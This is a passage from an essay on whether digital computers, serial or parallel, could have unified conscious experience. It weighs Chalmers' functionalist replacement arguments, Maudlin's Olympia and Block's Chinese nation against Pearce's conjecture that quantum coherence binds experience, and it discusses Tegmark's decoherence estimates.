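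Here ω_i is the oscillator's natural speed, and J_ij is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. A positive connection pulls two oscillators together and a negative one pushes them apart. If two oscillators with the same natural speed are 90 degrees apart and J is 1 in both directions, each moves about 5.7 degrees towards the other in a time step of 0.1, so the gap shrinks to about 78.5 degrees. If J is −1 instead, the gap grows to about 101.5 degrees. With positive connections among the features of each object and negative ones between objects, the square's units would settle on one phase and the circle's on another.

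Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues used synchronisation to help a network recognise overlapping handwritten digits (*Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics*, 2025). The units for one digit settled on one phase and those for the other on nearly the opposite phase. A 9 could get different phases in different pictures, so the phase is an index that doesn't depend on what the object is, like the ones Feng and Steinhardt found in language models. The network recognised the digits better than versions without synchronisation.

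Miyato, Löwe and colleagues applied the idea to more complicated pictures in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024). Each unit in their network is an arrow of fixed length that can turn in several dimensions, and connected units pull one another's arrows into line or push them apart. They tested how well the network could group the parts of up to ten textured objects in artificial scenes without being given the objects' locations. On a scale where random grouping scores 0 and perfect grouping 100, it scored 80.5, compared with 66.2 when the researchers replaced the oscillator update with a conventional one. In their main comparison, the network scored 88.5, ahead of all but one of the rival methods, most of which reserve a separate slot for each object. It also grouped objects in real photographs better than several standard image networks.

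These results provide little evidence about whether the brain uses synchrony. The arrows in the successful version rotated in four dimensions. When they rotated in only two, which is close to the original Kuramoto model and to an actual rhythm, the score dropped to 44.6, well below the score of the network without oscillators. Miyato and colleagues also note that the model's units, unlike real neurons, cannot go silent to signal that a feature is absent, because their length is fixed.

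*Kuramoto Attention* (2026) builds synchronisation into the attention layers of a language model. *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026) describes simulated spiking neurons that fire in alternate time windows for two squares. The squares differed in brightness, which made them easy to separate.

In all these networks, the rhythm exists only in simulated time. At each step, Miyato and colleagues' program computes every unit's new direction from the old directions of the others, which is the same procedure as the two tables.

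### What Pearce could still say

The chips that run these models usually do many operations at once, but each operation is arithmetic on stored numbers, so a serial machine could run the same networks. Digital computers can bind in the sense of working out which colour goes with which shape, or who lives where. They make mistakes, as do people who see a row of coloured letters for a fifth of a second.

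Pearce can accept all this, because his claim about neural networks concerns unified experience. Greff and colleagues set that meaning of "binding" aside in a footnote, and none of the experiments since then provides evidence about it. The index vectors explain why a model outputs "Bangkok" as the city where Bob lives, and "Paris" after a swap. That explanation works equally well whether the model has one experience, thousands of tiny ones or none.

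## The case that computation alone can unify experience

Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. On this view, a person sees the red square and the blue circle together because of how their neurons interact, and a computer model whose parts interacted in the same way would see them together too.

One of the best-known arguments for this comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he defended organizational invariance, the principle that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experience. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the earlier states of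 all the components and on outside input. The description is fine-grained enough if it determines what the system would do in any situation. Chalmers thinks that describing a brain at the level of neurons is probably enough. The principle covers every aspect of an experience, including whether the square and the circle both appear to one subject.

He presents it as a law of nature, not a truth of logic. He grants that we can imagine a silicon duplicate of a person that experiences nothing, but we can also imagine a world without relativity, and that doesn't show Einstein was wrong.

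### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers starts by supposing that the principle is false. Imagine Robot, a silicon copy of him with the same organisation but no experience. His argument then runs as follows:

1. A chip could do a neuron's job, sending out the same signals in response to the same inputs. Surgeons could replace his neurons one at a time until none remained and he had become a copy of Robot.
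2. The organisation stays the same at every stage, so he goes on saying the same things and making the same judgements.
3. If Robot experiences nothing, then somewhere along the way experience either stops suddenly or fades.
4. It does not stop suddenly. If it did, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, could wipe out a rich field of experience, and no known law of nature has a break like that.
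5. It does not fade. If it did, someone halfway along would be wrong about nearly everything he experienced, although his reasoning worked perfectly well.
6. Experience therefore stays throughout, and Robot has it too.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Chalmers calls the halfway person Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe talks about the players' bright red uniforms but sees only a pale pink, and he complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a slight twinge. In familiar cases of faded experience, abilities fade too. People who are falling asleep do not believe they are wide awake, and dogs, whose colour experience is presumably poorer than ours, are also worse at telling colours apart. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their ability to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe forms beliefs normally.

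The philosopher John Searle suggested that Joe might notice the change but be unable to say so. He would think "I'm going totally blind" while hearing his own voice report a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in Joe's head could correspond to that thought. Joe's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, and Searle presumably doesn't think the chips are having the thought.

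A sceptic can still ask why we should trust Joe's reports about his experience if we distrust Robot's, given that half of Joe's brain is the same as Robot's. Chalmers claims only that the alternatives are much less plausible, not that he has a proof.

A second argument concerns what the experience is like. Suppose Robot is conscious but sees blue where Chalmers sees red. If surgeons replaced Chalmers's brain with chips, a tenth at a time, at least one step would have to make a noticeable difference, since ten unnoticeable changes could not add up to the difference between red and blue. Now suppose they install the chips for that tenth alongside his own neurons, with a switch between the two. Each flip would change the colour he sees, but his organisation would stay the same, so he would never notice, even if he were paying full attention.

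### Whether the argument covers unity

Chalmers's examples are about colours, sounds and pains, but they can be extended to phenomenal binding. If neurons unified experience and chips did not, then at some point as chips replaced neurons, the red square and the blue circle would stop belonging to one experience, while the person still said that they saw both at once. Switching back and forth between the neurons and the chips could split and rejoin the experience every second without anyone remarking on it.

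This is odd, but perhaps less odd than Joe's case, in which one person is wrong about what he sees. If an experience splits, one subject may see only the square and another only the circle, and it is not obvious that either of them judges "I see both". Chalmers himself says that a system with no experience could make false reports about experience without anyone being mistaken, because nobody is there to be wrong. A critic could say something similar about a divided mind.

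The functionalist's best answer is that gradual replacement would probably not divide the mind all at once. At an early stage, perhaps only the circle would drop out. There would still be someone who saw the square, the table and the rest of the room, and was sure they saw the circle too. That person would be wrong in the same way as Joe. The conclusion would be weaker if unity could vanish only as a whole, but the functionalist could then object that replacing a single neuron had destroyed it.

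### What counts as running a computation

Functionalism needs a rule for which objects run which computations. Searle claimed that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a limited number of states. If they were right, a wall would also run a model of a human brain, and functionalists would have to call the wall conscious.

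Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993, published in 2012) proposes that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. There must be a way to map the system's physical states and inputs to formal ones so that being in state S and receiving input I reliably causes the system to enter the state the computation's rules prescribe. This must hold for every combination of state and input, including those that never occur.

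He describes the overall state of a complicated system as a list, [S¹, S², S³, ...], with one entry for each part. Each part has its own rule, and it is natural to require that each entry correspond to a separate region of the physical system. In the network that bound red to square by timing, for example, the rules for red, square, blue and circle turn [1, 1, 0, 0] into [0, 0, 1, 1]. Four lamps that flash in that order from a recording go through the same states, but they don't implement the network. If someone forced the lamps into the pattern for a red circle, [1, 0, 0, 1], the network's rules would require [0, 1, 1, 0] next, but the recording would still play whatever pattern came next in its sequence. To implement the network, a system has to follow the rules from any of the 16 possible patterns.

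A thousand parts that can each take ten values can form 10¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, and a wall has practically no chance of getting them all right. Putnam's mapping fails for the same reason as the lamps. He showed how to match a system's states to a machine's over some period, such as ten minutes, but not that the system would have followed the machine's rules if it had been in a different state. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers accepted that Putnam had shown the need for a better account of implementation.

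Chalmers argues that a brain model can meet the definition because each neuron can have an entry in the list and the connections determine the rules. The argument from noise again implies that each entry needs only finitely many values. The program is only a description, but a computer running it is a physical object whose voltages affect one another, much as neurons do.

Chalmers points out in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organisation. The replacement argument is his reason for thinking that experience also depends only on organisation. He accepts the common objection that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but he thinks experience is different because being wet requires water.

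Extending the argument to a serial machine takes a further step. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny workers, then letting one worker take over a neighbour's job and keep written records of both neurons' states. Eventually a single worker does everything, like Turing's clerk updating the two tables. Chalmers thinks the experience would survive and would belong to the whole system of worker and records. The worker would only make sure that one state led to the next, and would not feel the system's headache.

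Giving one worker the jobs of many chips is a bigger change than replacing a neuron with a chip. Two chips can affect each other directly and at the same time, whereas two rows in a table affect each other only when the worker processes them. Someone could therefore accept that replacing neurons with chips preserves experience but deny that handing the jobs to one worker does. Chalmers defends both changes on the same grounds, that the system's judgements never change.

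### A nation that acts as a mind

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Ned Block attacked the premise that the right organisation is enough. He imagined that the Chinese government persuades a billion people to run a human mind for an hour. They communicate by radio with one another and with an artificial body, and satellites display a letter for the system's current state. Each person carries out one line of a table of rules, for example sending output 191 and changing the letter from G to M if input 17 arrives while the letter is G. In later versions, each person does the job of one neuron instead. The body would behave as you do, but Block thought there was at least an initial doubt that the system would experience anything.

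He admitted that intuitions of this kind are notoriously fallible. Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to believe that a hundred billion neurons could produce experience, and yet they do. *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) extends this reply to every objection against experience in machines, because each is equally a puzzle about humans. The reply makes a conscious nation no more puzzling than a conscious brain, but it doesn't show that the nation is conscious. To show that it is, a functionalist needs the replacement argument, with people in place of chips.

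Block's table is also far too large for a billion people. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports an estimate by Paul and Patricia Churchland that an adequate table would need at least 10^30,000,000 workers. A version with one person per neuron would need about 86 billion. The choice of version also matters for binding, because in Block's a single letter represents the mind's entire state, and nothing represents red separately from square. Chalmers requires separate parts that affect one another as the brain's parts do. He could therefore deny that Block's original nation has a brain's organisation, but not that the neuron version does.

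Perhaps a crowd seems a poor candidate for a single subject because each of its members is already a subject. Putnam tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can consist of parts that could feel pain themselves, so a swarm of bees would not count as one sufferer. Block argued that this is too strict. He imagined tiny aliens flying spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. A human colonist eats and breathes matter made of these ships for years, until they make up most of the colonist's body. Block thinks the colonist would feel pain as before. If so, containing other minds does not by itself prevent something from having a mind of its own.

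### A brain in pieces

In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), Zuboff challenges the idea that an experience depends only on the pattern of neural firing. In his story, scientists keep a man's brain in a bath and give him pleasant experiences by making his neurons fire as they would in real life. When a watchman splits the brain in two, the scientists consider joining the halves by wire or radio, but either would delay the signals. Instead, they attach a device to each half that plays back the impulses that half would have received from the other. Each half now fires exactly as before, although neither affects the other.

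If the halves don't interact, they don't seem to need to run at the same time, so one laboratory can run its half one day and another can run the other half the next. Ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath and attendant. Then an attendant called Spoilar realises that one neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough for every experience anyone could have. Neurons of every type are already firing in the attendants' own heads, so the project is pointless. Worse, his own experiences might be no more than scattered firings of this kind, in which case he has no reason to trust what they have taught him about brains.

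A functionalist can avoid this conclusion by objecting to the playback devices. Wires and radio links preserve the causal connections between the halves, but the playback devices cut them. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, gives this reply on the functionalist's behalf. In an intact brain, it may be true that neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not. Once a device drives B, B fires regardless of what A does, so the neurons no longer run the same program.

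In Zuboff's story, the scientists first cut the causal links and then abandon the timing. A serial machine spreads the work out in time but keeps the causal links, because each new entry in the table depends on the old ones. The story's absurd ending is therefore a reason to insist on causal connection, and it does not count against a computer that works on one neuron at a time.

### A machine that is almost entirely idle

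Maudlin then attacked the functionalist's reliance on what a system would have done. He began with an imaginary machine called Klara, which runs a program that supposedly produces some experience, such as a toothache. Its tape is a row of water troughs, full for 1 and empty for 0. For any starting tape, one can work out in advance which troughs Klara will visit and what it will do at each.

Maudlin used this to design Olympia, a machine that does much less. He put the troughs in the order Klara would visit them and used pipes to link the copies of any trough that Klara would visit more than once. An arm passes along the row and fills or empties each trough as planned. The arm alone computes nothing of interest, since it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. So Maudlin added a float to each trough and chained it to a jammed copy of Klara. If the water is at an unexpected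 level, the float moves and releases that copy, which takes over from there. Olympia now responds correctly to every possible tape, so it runs the program. On the planned tape, however, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays still.

If running the program is enough for a toothache, Olympia has one. If a thin piece of metal were then hung between the gears of each jammed copy, the copies could no longer take over, so Olympia would no longer be running the program and should have no toothache. But the metal would touch nothing and the arm would move exactly as before, so the physical activity would be the same. Maudlin assumes that an experience depends on the physical activity that occurs while it lasts, and concludes that running a program cannot be sufficient for experience.

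Philosophers have defended computation in several ways. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misunderstood the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, proposes a definition of implementation based on changes in the material doing the computing, which makes the idle copies unnecessary. According to *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, a device that replays a planned series of changes has a different architecture from a Turing machine, even if it would respond like one to other inputs. Olympia would then not refute arguments that depend on Turing-machine architecture.

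Maudlin largely supplies the most convincing reply himself. He allows that a brain made of silicon chips or water pipes might be conscious, because its parts would actually affect one another as neurons do, whereas Olympia's parts do not. A functionalist can therefore require both that the system would respond correctly to other inputs and that its causal connections are at work during the experience. But a functionalist who adds the second requirement gives up the claim that running the right program is always enough.

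An ordinary serial emulation would still qualify, because the entries the processor looks up determine what it writes. Parts of the program are idle at any moment, but so are many of a brain's synapses. Maudlin asks us to imagine that someone records a person's brain activity, cuts a synapse that carried no signal, and then records exactly the same firing again. Nobody would conclude that the person was unconscious during the second recording.

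### Whether the parts have to be simultaneous

A serial machine might keep all the right causal connections and still seem too spread out in time to have a single unified experience, because it performs only one update at a time.

Brains also fail this test, at least at the level of spikes. A neuron that fires a one-millisecond spike ten times a second is silent for 99% of the time. When signals from the eyes first pass through the visual areas, neurons that respond to edges fire tens of milliseconds before those that respond to whole objects. If an experience had to consist of simultaneous spikes, most of what seems to belong to one glance would not be part of the same experience.

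One could require instead that the parts fall within some short period, such as 100 milliseconds. But a serial machine fast enough to run a brain model in real time, in steps of one millisecond, would update every neuron 100 times in that period. The rule would exclude slow machines and allow fast ones, whether serial or parallel. Slowing a computer's clock could then end an experience without changing any step of the computation. Block saw no reason why speed should matter, since we might meet intelligent beings so slow that we could understand them only through time-lapse films. Maudlin considered a machine that takes one step every thousand years and is in pieces for most of the time between steps. He found it very odd to think that such a machine could be conscious, but he could not turn that into an argument.

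Miłkowski (2011) considers timing crucial in research on cognition and objects that Chalmers's account of computation leaves it out. Timing does matter for behaviour, because a system can fail at a task by responding too late, but that doesn't settle whether experience also depends on how long the computation takes in real time.

People also easily confuse when the brain represents something with when that thing seems to happen. Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Time and the observer*, criticised the idea of a "Cartesian Theater", a place in the brain where everything comes together for consciousness. If there were such a place, we would experience things in the order they arrived there. In their alternative, the Multiple Drafts model, the brain identifies different features at different times and places, and the timing of those events does not determine the order we experience. In *Escape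 from the Cartesian Theater* (1992), they add that the idea of such a place often tempts even people who explicitly reject it.

*Representing time* (2004), a short explanation of their view, compares this to the sentence "B occurs after A", which mentions B first but places A earlier. Similarly, a serial machine can compute red before square and still record both as active at the same simulated step, so the model would not report that red came first.

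The distinction explains why a gap in processing need not show up as a gap in experience, but not why there is one experience. A diary can record that two guests arrived together without experiencing their arrival. A functionalist still needs Chalmers's argument, or one like it, to show that when a system represents the square and the circle as simultaneous, a single subject sees them both.

The machine is less scattered than it first appears, because at the end of each round its memory holds all the new values together in one table. A critic may answer that a stored number does nothing until the processor reads it. That would be a reason to care about activity, as Maudlin does, but the critic then has to say how much activity must happen at once, and spikes in a brain don't coincide very well either.

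### Where a critic has to disagree

One way to resist Chalmers is to deny that a chip could do everything a neuron does. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen points out that the principle of organizational invariance could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have a conscious system's organisation. Digital copies would then lack that organisation, so the principle would give no reason to think they were conscious. This objection requires evidence that brains do something relevant that digital hardware cannot reproduce.

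A critic who grants that the copy would have the same organisation has to reject the fifth step, and so accept that rational people could be entirely wrong about whether their experience is unified and that swapping neurons for chips could cause this error. Integrated information theory has this consequence because it allows two systems to behave identically but differ in consciousness. Pearce, who thinks a classical computer could never be a unified subject, has to deny either that the copy is possible or that its judgements about its own unity would be right. A critic with a narrower objection could accept parallel chips but reject the single worker, and would then have to explain why it matters whether two parts affect each other directly or through a processor.

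Chalmers's argument gives a fairly good reason to think that a digital copy with a brain's causal organisation would have a unified experience, even on a serial machine. The reason is weaker for unity than for colour, because it is less clear who would be mistaken if an experience split into separate ones. Because he argues by eliminating alternatives, he doesn't explain how separate events add up to one experience. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but says the same is true of neurons.

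## Pearce's argument that digital computers cannot unify experience

Unlike functionalists, Pearce thinks a system's experience depends on what the system physically is. He made the case in his 2012 essay and put it more simply when he talked to Vinding in 2021. In steps, the argument is:

1. Physicalism is true. Physics describes everything that happens, and a mind is not something extra added to a brain.
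2. There is no strong emergence. A property emerges weakly if someone could in principle work it out from the parts and the laws they follow, as a program's behaviour follows from its machine code. It emerges strongly if nobody could, however much they knew about the parts. Pearce compares strong emergence to magic.
3. Experience is the intrinsic nature of the physical. Equations describe how matter and energy behave, but not what they are in themselves. Following an idea of Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington, Pearce suggests that they are experience, mostly in tiny, simple pieces called micro-experiences. He calls this view non-materialist physicalism.
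4. Separate micro-experiences do not merge because of the roles they play in a program.
5. A digital computer's bits are separate. If they weren't, its programs would not run.
6. A digital computer is therefore at most a "micro-experiential zombie", a collection of tiny experiences with no subject who has them together.

An ordinary philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. A zombie of Pearce's kind might contain many scattered experiences, but no subject in it would see a whole square. Pearce calls these scattered experiences "mind-dust", a term he borrows from William James.

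Pearce thinks he doesn't need the third step to conclude that a computer would lack a mind. If its bits have no experience, a conscious computer would be a case of strong emergence. The third step addresses the reply that each bit might have a little experience. He told Vinding to imagine that every 1 and 0 in a running program were a "pixel" of experience.

Suppose four positions in memory stand for red, square, blue and circle, and each has its own speck of experience. The processor finds that red and square have the same index and prints "the square is red". It would print the same words if the specks were tastes or pains, or if there were none. The program's success is therefore no evidence that two specks have become one, and faster or more complicated code would only add more specks and more memory reads. But this doesn't prove that the specks could never merge.

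### Whether unity could emerge weakly

A functionalist can accept the ban on strong emergence and say that unity emerges weakly, as a traffic jam emerges from cars. The physicist Max Tegmark took roughly this view in a passage that Pearce quotes and answers in BLTC Research's *All At Sea?*. A guitar string's vibration is spread along the string, but it becomes a single item if we describe the string by the strength of each tone instead of the position of each point. Similarly, an ocean wave travels along although the water mostly bobs up and down. Tegmark thinks thoughts are probably patterns of this kind in a network of neurons, and concludes that there is no binding problem.

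Pearce replies that these patterns are single objects only to an outside observer. If millions of Americans performed a Mexican wave, someone in an aeroplane might see one wave, but each participant would only stand up and sit down. Nobody watches the brain's neurons from above in this way. Pearce makes a similar point about video games, whose characters are unified in the players' experience while the screen has only separate pixels.

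But a wave can capsize a boat when nobody is watching, and a pattern of neural firing can control a hand. Tegmark's examples show that something spread over many parts can be real and have effects, but not that it has an experience. Anyone who knew enough about water could deduce the wave, whereas nobody can yet deduce a unified experience from a description of neurons. Functionalists can attribute this to ignorance, while Pearce thinks it reveals a real gap. His fourth step is therefore a reasonable conjecture, but it assumes much of what functionalists deny.

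Pearce supports his argument with examples of crowds. If millions of people each felt a pinprick, there would be no additional person in agony, and if each heard one note, nobody would hear the symphony. Pearce (2020) says in *Humans and Intelligent Machines* that if China's population suddenly became a single subject, this would be an unexplained break in nature. These examples depend on the same fallible intuition as Block's nation thought experiment.

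The third step has its own difficulty. Philosophers call the question of how small experiences could form a larger one the combination problem. It arises for people who believe that neurons have small experiences, and a functionalist need not believe this. Pearce says in *Non-Materialist Physicalism* that studies with electrodes in awake people confirm that individual neurons have micro-experiences. But a person who reports a flash of colour when a researcher stimulates some cells is using the rest of their brain to see and report it, so the flash doesn't show that those cells would experience anything alone.

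### Why the argument also threatens brains

None of the six steps depends on serial processing, so Pearce can also apply the argument to parallel computers and neural networks, whether or not their units have tiny experiences of their own. A thousand processors that exchange signals are still a thousand separate things, so the argument gives no reason to prefer parallel hardware to serial.

Neurons are separate too, at least as textbooks describe them. Pearce notes that they are 20 to 40 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) apart at a chemical synapse, and about 3.5 nanometres apart at an electrical one. Firing at the same moment doesn't close these gaps. By his reasoning, a brain made of such neurons would also be a micro-experiential zombie, which he thinks is roughly what a brain is during dreamless sleep.

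But people who are awake have unified experiences, so either one of the steps is wrong or brains have some further means of binding. A functionalist will conclude that the fourth step is wrong, because ordinary neurons evidently produce unity and chips might too. Chalmers takes the mismatch between experience and brain structure as a reason to consider dualism, which rejects the first step. Pearce keeps all the steps and concludes that neurons are not purely classical.

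In the interview, Pearce agreed with Vinding's summary of the argument: experience is unified, and a mind is identical with something physical, so some physical state must have the same unity. Only a quantum-coherent state seems to qualify.

Even if people overestimate how unified their experience is, any unity at all needs explaining, as Percy and Gómez-Emilsson argued. Qualia Computing's *Phenomenal Binding is incompatible with the Computational Theory of Mind* argues that the parts of an experience are joined instantaneously, and that a classical system can't match this because a change in one part of it takes time to affect the others.

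Introspection can't support this stronger claim. A person who seems to see the square and the circle at once can't tell whether the events in their brain took a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) or 50 milliseconds. People have good evidence that their experience is unified over a brief moment, but Pearce's argument against classical systems requires unity at each instant.

An essay from FQxI (2025), an institute concerned with the foundations of physics, tries to rule out classical explanations more systematically. It argues that the contents of an experience can't be spread over time, like neurons that fire one after another in a loop, because the basic equations of classical physics use only the present state, so events from several past moments can't jointly define what exists now. It also argues that the contents can't be spread over space at a single moment, because every classical influence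 takes time to travel, so the parts can't share their information at that moment.

Both objections assume that an experience must be complete at an instant. A functionalist can reply that an experience is a process that takes time, like a conversation. Conversations don't appear in the equations either, but they can still happen in a classical world. The essay's argument will convince people who already think that an experience requires a single physical state that exists all at once.

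### Quantum coherence as a means of binding

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of states that would normally exclude one another. An electron's spin, for example, can be a combination of up and down. The superposition is coherent while its components keep a definite relation between their phases (their positions in a wave's cycle), which lets them reinforce or cancel each other. Contact with the surroundings soon scrambles this relation. After this process, called decoherence, the system behaves for practical purposes as if it were in one state or the other.

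Pearce's idea depends on the fact that a superposition is one physical state, not a collection of several. If physical states are experiences, a superposition that includes the neurons for edges, colour and movement would be a single experience of all three. He proposes that waking life is a very rapid succession of such states. He suspects that faster instruments would find superpositions where neuroscientists now record neurons firing in synchrony.

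The brain would also need the right superpositions. A superposition that amounted to seeing a purple dragon would not help an animal facing a lion, and Pearce calls bound states that don't fit the surroundings "psychotic". He thinks signals from the senses select suitable states, and he appeals to "quantum Darwinism", the physicist Wojciech Zurek's theory that some quantum states survive contact with their environment better than others. Pearce told Vinding that he had not derived any of this from quantum theory, and agreed that it sounds absurd.

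### How long coherence lasts in a brain

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long a neuron could remain in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, sodium ions (charged atoms) flow into its output fibre through bare patches on the surface. Tegmark considered a fibre 10 centimetres long and a hundredth of a millimetre thick, with a thousandth of its surface bare. About a million ions have to enter this fibre to change its voltage by a tenth of a volt.

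In the superposition, each of those ions is both inside and outside the membrane, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. One collision with a water molecule ends the superposition, because the molecule's quantum wavelength is only about 0.03 nanometres, so the collision depends on which side the ion is on. A collision with any of the million ions has the same effect, so the neuron's superposition lasts about a millionth as long as a single ion's would. Tegmark calculated that the neuron's superposition lasts about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

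In 2012 Pearce gave Tegmark's estimate of how long a superposition lasts in the brain as 10⁻¹³ seconds. That figure is for microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape, as Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski point out in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*. Pearce's proposal is about neurons, for which the estimate is 10⁻²⁰ seconds, ten million times shorter. A one-millisecond neural spike lasts about 10¹⁷ times as long as that.

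The estimates for microtubules are disputed. *Quantum Models of Mind* lists values from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, depending on the model. But it reports that Hagan and colleagues accepted Tegmark's result for firing neurons. *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics* describes that result as much more clearly established than any answer about microtubules.

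Pearce accepts the calculation too. Tegmark objects that thought and perception take milliseconds or longer, so such brief superpositions could play no part in them. In the BLTC Research appendix, Pearce grants that this would be decisive if neurons had to produce experience through some process. But if physical states already are experiences, he says, a superposition is an experience however short it is. He compares the succession of states to a film, which looks continuous at 24 frames a second and would still look continuous at a far higher rate.

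The comparison with film gives Pearce's argument little support. A film looks continuous because the viewer's visual system is slower than the projector and blends the frames. Pearce's account has no slower viewer inside the brain, and he warns against imagining one.

The distance between neurons is another problem. In 10⁻²⁰ seconds, light travels about three trillionths of a metre, roughly a thirtieth of the width of an atom. Neurons that respond to parts of the same object can be centimetres apart. No influence could pass between them while one of these states lasted, so the brain couldn't create a new joint state for each frame. Tegmark made the related point that such superpositions decohere while they are still forming. Pearce could answer that decoherence is never total, since he believes the whole universe remains in one superposition. But he also says the universe is not a mind, so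 leftover quantum connections can't be enough to make a mind.

Pearce's reasoning also has the awkward consequence that an ordinary PC's processor should have very brief unified experiences, though they would have nothing to do with its program. He accepts that quantum superposition doesn't break down in the processor, and he says a coherent superposition of neurons is one experience whether or not it does anything useful. The difference between a brain and a PC would then be that the brain's brief states match what it is perceiving, and only an experiment could show that they do.

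### Whether entanglement gives the right kind of unity

Two systems are entangled when they have a joint quantum state that doesn't divide into a separate state for each. Entanglement resembles the unity Pearce is looking for, but it is not obviously the same as the unity of seeing red and square as one object.

Suppose one neuron responds to red and another to square, with 1 meaning firing and 0 meaning silent. If both are definitely firing, their joint state is 11. This state can be separated into "red is firing" and "square is firing", so the neurons are not entangled. They are entangled in an equal superposition of 11 and 00, which cannot be separated this way. Neither neuron then has a definite state of its own, and measuring both would find them both firing or both silent, with equal probability. This superposition joins the two neurons, but half of it is a state in which neither responds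 to anything. It is hard to see why this should be what seeing a red square is like, and Pearce's proposal doesn't yet specify which superposition corresponds to which visual experience.

Entanglement also can't carry information from one system to another, according to the no-communication theorem. The red neuron therefore can't use entanglement to signal to the square neuron that it is firing. FQxI's essay acknowledges this theorem and admits that treating an entangled system as a single entity is a contestable interpretation. The essay rejected classical physics because separate parts can't share information instantly, but entangled parts can't either, so its case for quantum binding depends on treating the entangled system as a single entity.

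### How Penrose and Hameroff's theory differs

The best-known quantum theory of consciousness is orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch-OR, by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. They propose that microtubules inside neurons perform quantum computations, which end when gravity collapses the quantum state into a definite one. Standard quantum mechanics does not include this gravitational collapse. Penrose also argued that mathematicians can grasp truths that no algorithm could prove.

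Pearce disagrees with nearly all of this. Pearce (2016) stresses that he is proposing no new principle of physics. He thinks superpositions never collapse, and that his conjecture would be false if they did collapse in the brain. He also thinks quantum binding evolved hundreds of millions of years ago because it helped animals perceive their surroundings, whereas evolution is very unlikely to have favoured a talent for unprovable theorems.

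*Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024) suggests a third possibility, that an experience arises whenever a superposition forms and that entanglement unifies it. This proposal is closer to Pearce's view than to Penrose's.

The disagreement matters for emulation. If Penrose is right, brains do something that no digital computer could calculate, even with unlimited time. On Pearce's account, a digital computer could in principle calculate everything a brain does, because standard quantum mechanics is computable. But the calculation might take far too long, and the computer would not have a unified experience while doing it.

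### The proposed experiment

Pearce has described a result that would refute his conjecture, which is unusual for a theory of consciousness. His test, in *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, uses living neurons in a dish. Experimenters would first train the neurons to recognise several objects, then record which neurons fire together for each object. Finally, they would look for signs of superposition in those neurons on timescales shorter than a femtosecond.

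The last step would use matter-wave interferometry. In existing experiments, physicists send molecules through a fine grating. Each molecule behaves like a wave that passes through several slits at once, and the molecules collect in bands that classical particles would not form. Pearce's examples are molecules of 60 and 70 carbon atoms. A neuron has trillions of atoms, and experimenters can't cool it to protect its coherence, because it has to stay alive and working.

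He lists three possible results. The experimenters might find no interference, which would suggest that superpositions break down in neurons. They might find interference that has no relation to the object, as most neuroscientists would expect. Or they might find superpositions that involve exactly the neurons that fire together for that object. Only the last result would support his conjecture, and he says either of the others would refute it.

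A match of this kind would surprise physicists and neuroscientists. It would show that the brain's quantum states correspond to what it perceives, but not that those states are experiences. The test also depends on the neurons that represent one object firing in synchrony. The experiments with monkeys found little evidence of this, so Pearce may need another way to identify which neurons represent the same object.

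Pearce said that existing instruments could not perform the interferometry, and he was not especially optimistic when Vinding asked him in 2021 whether experiments would settle the matter soon. Other researchers have also proposed tests. Scientific American's *Experiments Prepare to Test Whether Consciousness Arises from Quantum Weirdness* describes newly proposed experiments intended to connect quantum effects with the brain, and the 2024 paper proposes a series of experiments in quantum biology. FQxI's essay recommends comparing detailed recordings of whole brains with what people report experiencing, and predicted in 2025 that the best version of this would become possible within a few decades.

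To support quantum binding, an experiment has to show that a coherent state extends across the relevant neurons and changes with what they represent. Evidence of some quantum effect inside neurons would not be enough, because quantum effects occur in all matter, including the silicon in a PC. Pearce says that the discovery of quantum vibrations in microtubules, which some people count in favour of Orch-OR, will not persuade that theory's critics.

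### What quantum binding would cost an emulation

If Pearce is right, a model that includes only spikes, or even every ion channel, leaves out the states that bind experience. An emulator could try to simulate those states, but the computation needed to do so exactly grows very quickly with the size of the system.

The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit, a system with two basic states, 0 and 1, that can also be in any superposition of them. Two qubits have four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11), three have eight, and N have 2ᴺ. An exact simulation has to store a complex number for each combination. At the usual precision, each number takes 16 bytes, so the total is 2ᴺ⁺⁴ bytes, which doubles with every added qubit. One tebibyte (TiB) is 1,024 gibibytes (GiB), or about 1.1 trillion bytes.

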